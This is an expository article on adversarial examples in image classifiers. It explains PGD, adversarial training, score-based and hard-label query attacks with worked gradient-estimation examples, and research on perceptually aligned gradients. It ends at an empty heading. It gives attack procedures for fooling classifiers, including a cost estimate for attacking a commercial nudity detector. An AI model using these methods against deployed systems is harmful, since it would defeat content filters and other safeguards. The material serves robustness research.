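# Input gradients of adversarially trained models and the number of queries needed to attack them

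## What are input gradients, adversarial training and black-box query attacks?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. The program represents an image as a list of d numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually between 0 and 1. Three image datasets recur in this field: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, with d = 3,072) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Many attack papers target Inception v3, an ImageNet network with d = 268,203.

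Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, L, which is small when the correct class scores high and large when it does not. To find the right adjustment, the training software differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. One can equally hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, g, a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. For a small change δ to an image x,

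L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The effect of a change thus depends on its size, on the length of the gradient and on how well the two line up. A change at right angles to the gradient does almost nothing.

Instead of the loss, attack papers often differentiate the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. This difference is positive while the prediction is correct and reaches zero at the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Its value at the original image is the margin, m.

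### Adversarial examples and how to find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named *adversarial examples* and reported that a carefully chosen change, too small to see, could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. Under the modern definition, an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid image, within a distance ε of x (the perturbation budget), that the model misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

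Two ways of measuring the distance in "no further than ε" are common. The Euclidean norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same norm as a small change to many. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. Under a maximum-norm limit of 4/255, all pixel values may change at once, each by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

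In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that for a linear model, the most damaging change under the maximum norm shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They proposed applying the same step, x + ε·sign(g), to neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method.

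Real networks are only roughly linear, so a gradient that was accurate at x may mislead at the far end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest: along sign(g) for the maximum norm, along g itself for the Euclidean norm.
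4. If the step has left the budget, return to the nearest allowed point. For the maximum norm this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of where it began.
5. Repeat from step 2.

(The loss goes up here. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

### Adversarial training

The obvious defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST using the one-step method, and the network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. A random change is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it seldom makes an image harder to classify.

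The version in use today comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so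 adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

PGD only approximates the solution to the inner problem and isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, but experiments suggest that it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, it reached many different end points with very similar losses and no outliers. Adversarial training does depend on the quality of the inner attack. When they trained with the one-step method at large ε, the network overfitted to that method's narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

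The training recipe has changed little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD and evaluated their robustness at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. Below, "adversarially trained" models are those trained with this recipe, and "standard" models are those trained only on unmodified images.

### What the attacker can see

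PGD needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs, and each submission is one query. The output includes the class scores in a score-based attack, but only the predicted label in a decision-based, or hard-label, attack.

Both situations occur in commercial services. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, described Clarifai's nudity detector, which returned a probability. It cost $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would have cost about $2,400. Google Photos labelled pictures without giving a score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, note that many deployed systems deliberately withhold scores,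 for privacy or to save resources on mobile devices.

Attacks need far more queries when the model returns only labels instead of scores. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores and 2.7 million with labels alone. Some attackers also have a surrogate model, a network of their own whose gradients they can compute, and use it to guess which changes to an input will fool the target.

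Black-box attacks are also useful to defenders because they can expose gradient masking, where a defence stops the gradient from pointing to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested an MNIST model that Mądry's group had adversarially trained under the maximum norm, but they allowed the attacks perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 2.5. The model remained correct on 36.0% of images under PGD with 100 random restarts, but on only 2.4% under their attack, which uses no gradients.

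### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can recover gradient information by nudging the image and watching the score move. Let f be the score difference defined above, u a random direction and μ a small step. Then [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ approximates g·u, the slope of f in the direction u. Multiplying this slope by u and averaging over n random directions gives the estimator that most gradient-based query attacks use in some form, and that Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still take as the one to defend against:

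estimate of g = (1/n) × the sum over i of { [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)]/μ } uᵢ

A three-pixel "image" shows how it works. Take f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.7, whose gradient is (2, −1, 3) everywhere, and let x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Then f(x) = 0.3, which is also the margin. Attacks usually draw u from a normal distribution, but entries of +1 and −1 serve as well and are easier to do by hand. With μ = 0.01, four directions give:

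| Direction u | f(x + μu) | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.34 | 4 | (4, 4, 4) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.30 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.24 | −6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0.32 | 2 | (−2, −2, 2) |

The last column averages to (2, −1, 3), the true gradient, after five queries including the one for f(x). The match is exact because these four directions balance each other perfectly. Random draws balance only on average, which is the condition that Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, state for the method: the products uᵢuⱼ must average to one when i = j and to zero otherwise. (Here i and j number the entries of a single direction.)

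The attacker now runs PGD with the estimate in place of the gradient. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.06, one step against the signs of the estimate moves the input to (0.44, 0.56, 0.44), where f is −0.06 and the prediction has changed.

### Random search

A random-search attack proposes a change without estimating the gradient, queries the model once, and keeps the change only if f goes down. On the toy function, lowering the first pixel by 0.06 reduces f from 0.30 to 0.18, so the attacker keeps that change. Lowering the second pixel raises f to 0.24, so the attacker discards that change and raises the pixel instead, which reduces f to 0.12. Lowering the third pixel brings f to −0.06, which ends the attack.

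Square Attack, the best-known method of this kind, starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at plus or minus ε. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour channel inside it to plus or minus ε. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and every proposal uses nearly the whole budget. The shape of the proposals matters. On a standard ResNet-50, another common ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares of constant colour shift, but 401 when they changed the same number of pixels scattered over the image with independent signs.

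### Counting success and queries

Papers report an attack's success rate and the mean or median number of queries it used. The success rate is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within a query limit, often 10,000 per image. Researchers normally compute the mean or median over successful attacks only.

The mean number of queries is hard to interpret without the success rate, and vice versa. An attack that fails on every hard image will have a low mean, and a better attack can look slower because it also succeeds on images that take more queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives an example from Inception v3. An older method averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of images. One of the paper's new methods averaged 1,781 queries but failed on only 11.6%. On the images that the older method had solved, the new one averaged only 1,214.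 This problem is greater when comparing standard and adversarially trained models, because attack success rates differ enormously between them.

### The puzzle

Each query gives roughly one number about the gradient, the slope in one direction. The gradient has d unknown entries, so recovering an arbitrary gradient should take about d queries. For Inception v3, that means 268,204 queries with one probe per pixel value. *ZOO* (2017), an early attack that estimated slopes pixel by pixel with two probes each, gives a figure of 536,406 queries for a single full gradient. Using random directions does not, in general, remove this dependence on d. Duchi and colleagues proved that for convex functions, methods limited to pairs of function values need on the order of d times as many steps as methods that have the gradient.

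Square Attack fooled the standard Inception v3 on 99.7% of images at a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. It used a mean of 197 queries and a median of 24.

An attacker does not need the whole gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used the correct signs for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, and fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images with a single step. The same paper found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, and that the gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. *Subspace Attack* (2019) suggested that the attacker's problem has a lower intrinsic dimension than the pixel count. *AutoZOOM* (2018) reported that searching in a reduced space cut ImageNet queries by at least 95%.

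Much of this saving disappears against adversarially trained models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Square Attack's success rate was 79.04% on a standard ResNet-50 and 16.06% on an adversarially trained one.

One possible explanation is that adversarial training breaks up a set of gradient directions shared across images. If a standard model's gradients lie mostly in a small set of such directions, an attacker can learn the set once and search only there. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations have this low-rank structure, but their proof covers only one image at a time. It shows that the best perturbation of a locally linear model lies in the span of that image's own class gradients, and so in at most as many dimensions as there are classes.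 Whether different images share those dimensions has to be measured.

A larger margin would also increase the number of queries needed, even if the directions were arranged the same way, because the attacker would have to move the score further within the same budget. Shorter gradients would too, since each change of a given size would move the score less. The gradients might also be spread over the image in patterns that stripes and squares match poorly.

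Margin and gradient length have to be judged together, by their ratio m/‖g‖, because dividing all of a model's scores by ten shrinks both tenfold without changing any prediction or adversarial example. For a locally linear model, this ratio is the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary. In the three-pixel example it is 0.3/√14, or about 0.08.

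## Why do the input gradients of adversarially trained models resemble the objects in the image?

An input gradient has one entry per pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. This picture looks like television static for a standard model, but for an adversarially trained model it usually shows the outlines of the object in the photograph. Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned when people can recognise features of the object or its class in them.

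### The first observations

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described the effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They plotted loss gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. For the colour images, they only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while the standard networks' gradients had no pattern a person could make out. Adversarial examples may not be essential to the effect, since they credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with finding more recognisable gradients in digit and character classifiers trained with a penalty on the gradient.

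In a second test, Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient much further. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with a Euclidean budget of 0.314, then ran PGD on it with a budget of 4.7, about fifteen times larger. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained with a budget of 1 and attacked with a budget of 40. The adversarial examples for the adversarially trained networks often looked like pictures of another class, while those for standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. This is also evidence against gradient masking, because the gradient led to images of other classes once the budget was large enough.

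Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this test into an image generator. They fitted a normal distribution to the images of a class, drew a blurry random image from it, and used PGD to lower the loss for that class. On ImageNet, the results reached an Inception Score of 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. However, the score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, which may favour this method because its images are essentially adversarial examples, and those often fool other classifiers too. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, the method scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, so its pictures, though recognisable, were not close to real photographs by that measure.

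All these networks had trained on adversarial examples, so the effect could have been a quirk of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for it under randomized smoothing, a different defence. Randomized smoothing replaces a network's scores f(x) with their average over noisy copies of the image:

smoothed score at x = average of f(x + z), where each entry of z is random normal noise with standard deviation σ

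A small change to x hardly alters this average, and the prediction provably stays constant within a certain Euclidean distance of x. The gradient of the smoothed score is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, so the parts that vary randomly from copy to copy tend to cancel. Kaur and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been trained on images with random noise but not on adversarial examples. They averaged 20 noisy gradients at each PGD step, and the attack again produced features of the target class. At σ = 1.00 the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it produced fragments scattered across the image.

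### Judging the resemblance

In most of this work, researchers judge alignment by eye, from either a picture of the gradient or the result of an attack with a large budget. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) defend the second method in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, arguing that no single gradient is correct because there are countless ways to make a cat look more like a dog.

To measure the resemblance numerically, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared the gradient with the edges of the image. They computed how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and correlated the logarithm of that value with the logarithm of the gradient's absolute value. Over 10,000 ImageNet validation images, the average correlation was −0.44 for a standard Swin Transformer and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one.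 The standard model's gradient thus tended to be larger in flat regions, such as plain backgrounds. The measure is crude because it counts the edges of irrelevant objects and ignores the sign of each gradient entry.

Another measure compares the gradient with the image itself. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) quotes a theorem by Etmann and colleagues that uses |x·g|/‖g‖, the length of the projection of the image x onto the direction of g, where g is the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores. In a linear two-class model with no constant term, that difference is g·x, so this measure of alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary, which is the model's robustness at x. For neural networks, the theorem gives only an upper bound with an extra term, and the relation is weaker.

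### Why small-perturbation training favours visible features

Tsipras and colleagues explain the resemblance by which features a model can rely on when its inputs may be attacked. A simplified version of their example has a label y of +1 or −1 and 10,001 input values. The first value equals y 95% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 is 0.04y plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1, so on its own it predicts y barely better than chance. The average of these 10,000 values has mean 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99.9% of the time.

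An attacker who shifts each of these weak values by 0.08 against the label turns their average into −0.04y, and a classifier that relies on that average is almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the first value. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier in this setting exceeds 99% accuracy but falls below 1% under attack. Adversarial training produces a linear classifier that keeps 95% accuracy against any maximum-norm budget below 1. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so adversarial training moves the gradient from 10,000 weak features to one strong feature.

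That explains why the gradient is concentrated, but not why it resembles the object in the image. Tsipras and colleagues add that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a model that ignores them too should respond to what people see. The argument is plausible but loose, since many different models could ignore the same small changes.

### The off-manifold explanation

An earlier conjecture, mentioned in the image-synthesis paper *MAGIC* (2022), held that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the set of natural images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more exact account, with definitions and a mechanism.

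Almost all random settings of the pixels look like static, so natural images fill a tiny part of pixel space. We assume they form a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At any image, the directions along this surface are called on-manifold and together form the tangent space. A small step in one of them might change the lighting slightly or turn a dog's head. Directions perpendicular to the tangent space are called off-manifold, and a small step in one of them gives an image that no camera would produce. The input gradient g is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, g = g_on + g_off. These parts are perpendicular, so ‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖².

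The formal argument compares the model's response to two kinds of noise:

1. Add noise u to the image, with variance σ² in every entry. For small σ the output changes by about g·u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖².
2. Remove the on-manifold part of the noise and add only the rest. The average squared change is now σ²‖g_off‖².
3. Divide the second by the first. The result is ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

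A model is thus relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly on the manifold. These two descriptions are nearly equivalent because both refer to the same ratio, so an explanation has to show why robust training lowers that ratio.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss preserves only g_on, because classifying natural images correctly requires the scores to change along the manifold from one class to another. Slopes that point off the manifold don't affect the loss on natural images, so standard training can leave them in place. A penalty on the gradient's squared length acts on both parts equally, but it can reduce g_off without lowering accuracy, while reducing g_on eventually lowers it. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof for neural networks.

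*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide the generator because of the same freedom: a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily with no effect on its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. This change would not hinder an attacker, who works with score differences, but slopes off the manifold do affect those differences.

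### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an image has two pixels. The first is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always 0, so natural images lie on the horizontal axis. A linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts A when f is positive, and its input gradient is (w₁, w₂) everywhere.

Suppose training minimises the loss (f(x) − y)², with y = +1 for A and −1 for B. For both images, the loss equals (w₁ − 1)². It does not depend on w₂, so standard training leaves w₂ at its starting value. If that value is 2, the input gradient after training is (1, 2), which points 63° away from the informative axis.

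If we now add the penalty 0.1(w₁² + w₂²) and continue gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, every step multiplies w₂ by 0.9. The first weight, w₁, settles at 0.91, where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel.

| Steps with the penalty | Gradient | Angle from the informative axis | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 2.00) | 63° | 0.45 |
| 10 | (0.91, 0.70) | 37° | 0.79 |
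| 20 | (0.91, 0.24) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 30 | (0.91, 0.08) | 5° | 1.00 |

Adversarial training has the same effect. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change f by up to ε‖w‖, so the worst-case loss is (|w₁ − 1| + ε‖w‖)². Moving w₂ towards zero always lowers this loss. For any ε between 0 and 1, the best gradient is (1, 0). When ε is above 1, the attacker can move each image past the midpoint between the classes, and the best gradient is (0, 0), so the output no longer depends even on the informative coordinate.

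The distance to the boundary more than doubled as the gradient turned, but the predictions on the two natural images did not change. In this example, alignment always comes with extra distance, which alone makes attacks harder.

### Why the object and not the background

A gradient could lie on the manifold of natural images and still highlight the grass behind the dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, from the distractor, the pixels that are statistically independent of it. They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier that anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the images arise. Its gradient for class i is

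∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − the sum over classes j of p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

where p(x | j) is the probability density of image x among images of class j. In the distractor pixels, ∇log p(x | j) is the same for every class. Call it b. The formula gives b minus a weighted average of identical copies of b, which is zero. The gradient of the ideal classifier thus vanishes on the background and stays on the object.

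Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on the signal part of the manifold. They also note that separating signal from distractor is not always useful. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background can also carry information about the class, which leaves no distractor. A network may also pick up the wrong signal. Santurkar and colleagues found that some of their horse-and-zebra classifiers changed the background instead of the animal.

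### The experiments, and what happens as the training budget grows

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Theirs described each CIFAR-10 image with 128 numbers, which gave a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image within the 3,072-dimensional input space. They then trained ResNet-18 networks with different robust methods, at many strengths and with ten random seeds, and measured how much the output changed under on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same size.

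With little or no robust training, off-manifold perturbations changed the output more than on-manifold ones. As robust training grew stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same, until on-manifold perturbations had the larger effect. Even stronger training also lowered the on-manifold response, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The two-dimensional example fails in the same way when ε exceeds 1.

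The experiment supports the direction of the change, but the reversal alone does not show that the gradient lies on the manifold, because there are 2,944 off-manifold dimensions and only 128 on-manifold ones. If equal-sized perturbations of the two kinds changed the output equally, 96% of the gradient's squared length would still be in off-manifold directions. For that share to fall to half, the typical response to an on-manifold perturbation would have to be about 4.8 times the response to an off-manifold one of the same size.

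Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment separately, by comparing the classifier's gradient with the score ∇log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. This score, which is unrelated to class scores, was estimated with a diffusion model, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another neural network and tracks human judgement well. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose gradually with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Adversarially trained networks on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images showed the same pattern. The best-aligned models were accurate and relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold. With the strongest robust training, the gradients were no longer recognisable.

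In another experiment, the researchers placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor that carried no information about the label, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

Newer work mostly builds on this account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to define distances between images, on the grounds that their gradients follow the manifold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) adds an example from model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct a person's face from a face recognition model trained on it. For the two identities shown, the adversarially trained models' gradients traced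 the eyes, nose, mouth and contours throughout the attack.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust training produces aligned gradients, does training for aligned gradients produce robustness? Ganz and colleagues tested this without showing the network any perturbed images. They added a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × the sum over classes c of [1 − cosine(gradient of the score of class c, target direction for class c)]

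Because the term uses a cosine, it depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. The target direction can't come from a robust model, or the test would be circular. Three of the four targets point along r − x, from the current image x towards a representative r of class c. The representative is an arbitrary training image, the mean of the class, or the nearest image of that class from a limited set. The fourth target is a diffusion model's score for images of class c minus its score for images in general, which by Bayes' rule estimates ∇log p(c | x).

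The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 as the percentage of test images classified correctly. The attack was AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong white-box and black-box attacks.

| Training | Unmodified images | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Maximum-norm budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned to the class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
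| Aligned to the nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

On CIFAR-100, training with the diffusion targets gave 29.25% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, against 30.51% for adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets did much better than adversarial training, with 43.53% against 28.30% at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. Raising λ made the gradients look more like the target classes and also raised robustness. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training methods improved them by 0.91 to 5.25 percentage points.

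These experiments are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation. They show that alignment is more than a by-product of robustness. It is harder to tell whether the gradients' recognisable look causes the robustness, because the extra term changes other things as well. With the class-mean target, for example, a class score whose gradient always points along r − x depends only on the distance between x and r, and rises as x approaches r. The term thus pushes the network towards comparing distances to ten fixed templates, which is a very smooth way to classify. The gradient may also shorten, as it did in the two-dimensional example, even though the cosine does not depend on its length. A cleaner test would replace the class representatives with fixed patterns of static, to see how much robustness comes from smooth targets that nobody could recognise.

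In a related experiment on full ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer so that its class gradients followed the edges of the image. It classified 35.02% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with zero for a standard model and 56.16% for an adversarially trained one. They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But they also report an edge correlation of 0.61 for the edge-trained model and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one, using the largest gradient entry at each pixel for the model's target class. The edge-trained model was far less robust despite its higher correlation, so other properties must account for much of the difference in robustness.

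Chan and colleagues tested the idea before either paper appeared, by training CIFAR-10 networks to imitate the gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. Their best student kept 43.0% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, close to the 45.3% from ordinary adversarial training. Another version kept 58.8% under a five-step attack but only 18.7% under 100 steps. Gradient imitation can make weak attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples, so results in this area depend heavily on which attack is used. The students also had to match every entry of the teacher's gradient, and so its length as well as its direction, which makes the experiment a poor test of direction alone.

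### Alignment at small budgets

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at four maximum-norm budgets. They attacked each network with ten-step PGD and recorded the percentage of images it still classified correctly:

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
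| None (standard) | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

The gradients resembled the image at every training budget, including 1/255, and attacks with a budget of 32/255 made cats look like dogs and frogs look like deer. The network trained at 1/255 showed both effects, even though it lost no accuracy on unmodified images and had almost no resistance to attacks at 8/255.

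Aligned gradients therefore do not guarantee robustness at any particular budget. The off-manifold account makes this less surprising, because the classification loss doesn't constrain the off-manifold slopes. A weak penalty can therefore remove much of them, as any positive ε does in the two-dimensional example. But alignment here was judged by eye, and Srinivas and colleagues' measure rose gradually, so people may recognise an outline long before the gradient is as aligned as it can get. The network trained at 1/255 also has some robustness, since 34.33% against 0.01% is a large difference at four times its training budget.

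### How far from natural images does the resemblance extend?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran a harder test of whether these gradients can generate recognisable objects. They started from uniform random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. For a network with 43% robust accuracy at 8/255, the images for every class still looked like noise. For a network with 60%, dogs and horses were recognisable. For the most robust of the four networks compared, with 71%, deer were recognisable too, but most classes were not.

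This result is much weaker than the pictures Santurkar and colleagues generated. The starting point probably explains part of the difference, because a random image drawn from the statistics of a class already has roughly the right colours and layout, while uniform noise has neither. The off-manifold account applies to gradients at natural images, not to gradients far from them. Both findings can therefore be true, but the common claim that adversarially trained networks see as people do is too strong.

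### Recognisable gradients and shared directions

If the gradient is largest at the edges in a photograph, alignment might save an attacker queries, because the attacker can find the edges without querying the model and so knows which pixels to change first. But the edge correlation uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether to make a pixel lighter or darker, and a perturbation with random signs is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

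A recognisable gradient for each image also doesn't show that different images share gradient directions. If one photograph has a dog on the left, another has a car on the right, and each gradient is zero outside its object, then the two gradients are nonzero at different pixels. Their cosine similarity is therefore zero, however clear the outlines are.

The manifold account leaves the question open for a similar reason. Each image has a low-dimensional tangent space, but its orientation can change from one image to the next. If natural images formed a circle in a plane, for example, the tangent direction would be vertical at the rightmost point and horizontal at the top. Each gradient would lie along one direction, but the gradients of all the images together would span the plane.

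Gradients that look like noise can also be shared across inputs. In Tsipras and colleagues' linear example, the standard classifier spreads its weights over thousands of weak features, and a picture of those weights would mean nothing to a person. The gradient is the same for every input, so an attacker who learned it once could use it on all of them.

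## Are these gradients smaller, smoother and less noisy?

People who describe an adversarially trained model's gradients as less noisy may have any of three things in mind:

- Grain is variation from pixel to pixel within a single gradient. It makes a picture of the gradient look like static.
- Instability is change in the gradient from one input to another nearby.
- Estimation error is the gap between the true gradient and the one an attacker infers from queries.

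A gradient can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear model with random weights has a very grainy gradient, but the gradient is the same at every input, so every finite difference gives the exact slope in the direction tested. An attacker who tries too few directions will still estimate the gradient poorly.

### Measuring size and smoothness

To first order, the Euclidean norm ‖g‖ of the input gradient determines how much a perturbation of limited Euclidean norm can raise the loss. The L1 norm ‖g‖₁, the sum of the entries' absolute values, does the same for a perturbation of limited maximum norm.

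Adversarially trained models have much smaller loss gradients than standard ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues averaged the L1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 ImageNet images and found 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For the Swin Transformer, the average was 3,892 with standard training and 37 with adversarial training. Within the adversarially trained Swin, the average was 11 on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack and 76 on the rest.

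However, a model can have a small loss gradient without being robust. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is nearly flat once that probability is close to one. The standard ResNet-50 withstood ten-step PGD on 0.25% of images, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. On those images the gradient's L1 norm averaged only 0.03, which is probably why PGD stalled.

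Smoothness depends on second derivatives. The Hessian, H, is the d-by-d matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and a small step δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. Its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, κ, is the most the gradient can change per unit of Euclidean distance. This is the usual measure of curvature, but dividing all of a model's losses by ten also divides κ by ten. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide it by the length of the gradient:

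normalised curvature C = κ/‖g‖

Over a short step, the relative change in the gradient is at most C times the step's length. If C is 2, the gradient changes by at most about 20% of its own length over a step of length 0.1.

The local linearity error tests straightness over a wider region. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives the recipe. Draw two random points x₁ and x₂ from the maximum-norm box around the image, pick a random point on the line between them, and compare the loss there with a straight-line interpolation:

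error = | L((1 − w)x₁ + wx₂) − (1 − w)L(x₁) − wL(x₂) |², with w random between 0 and 1

This takes three passes through the network and no derivatives. Unlike C, it still depends on the scale of the loss.

### Adversarial training limits how much the network amplifies a change

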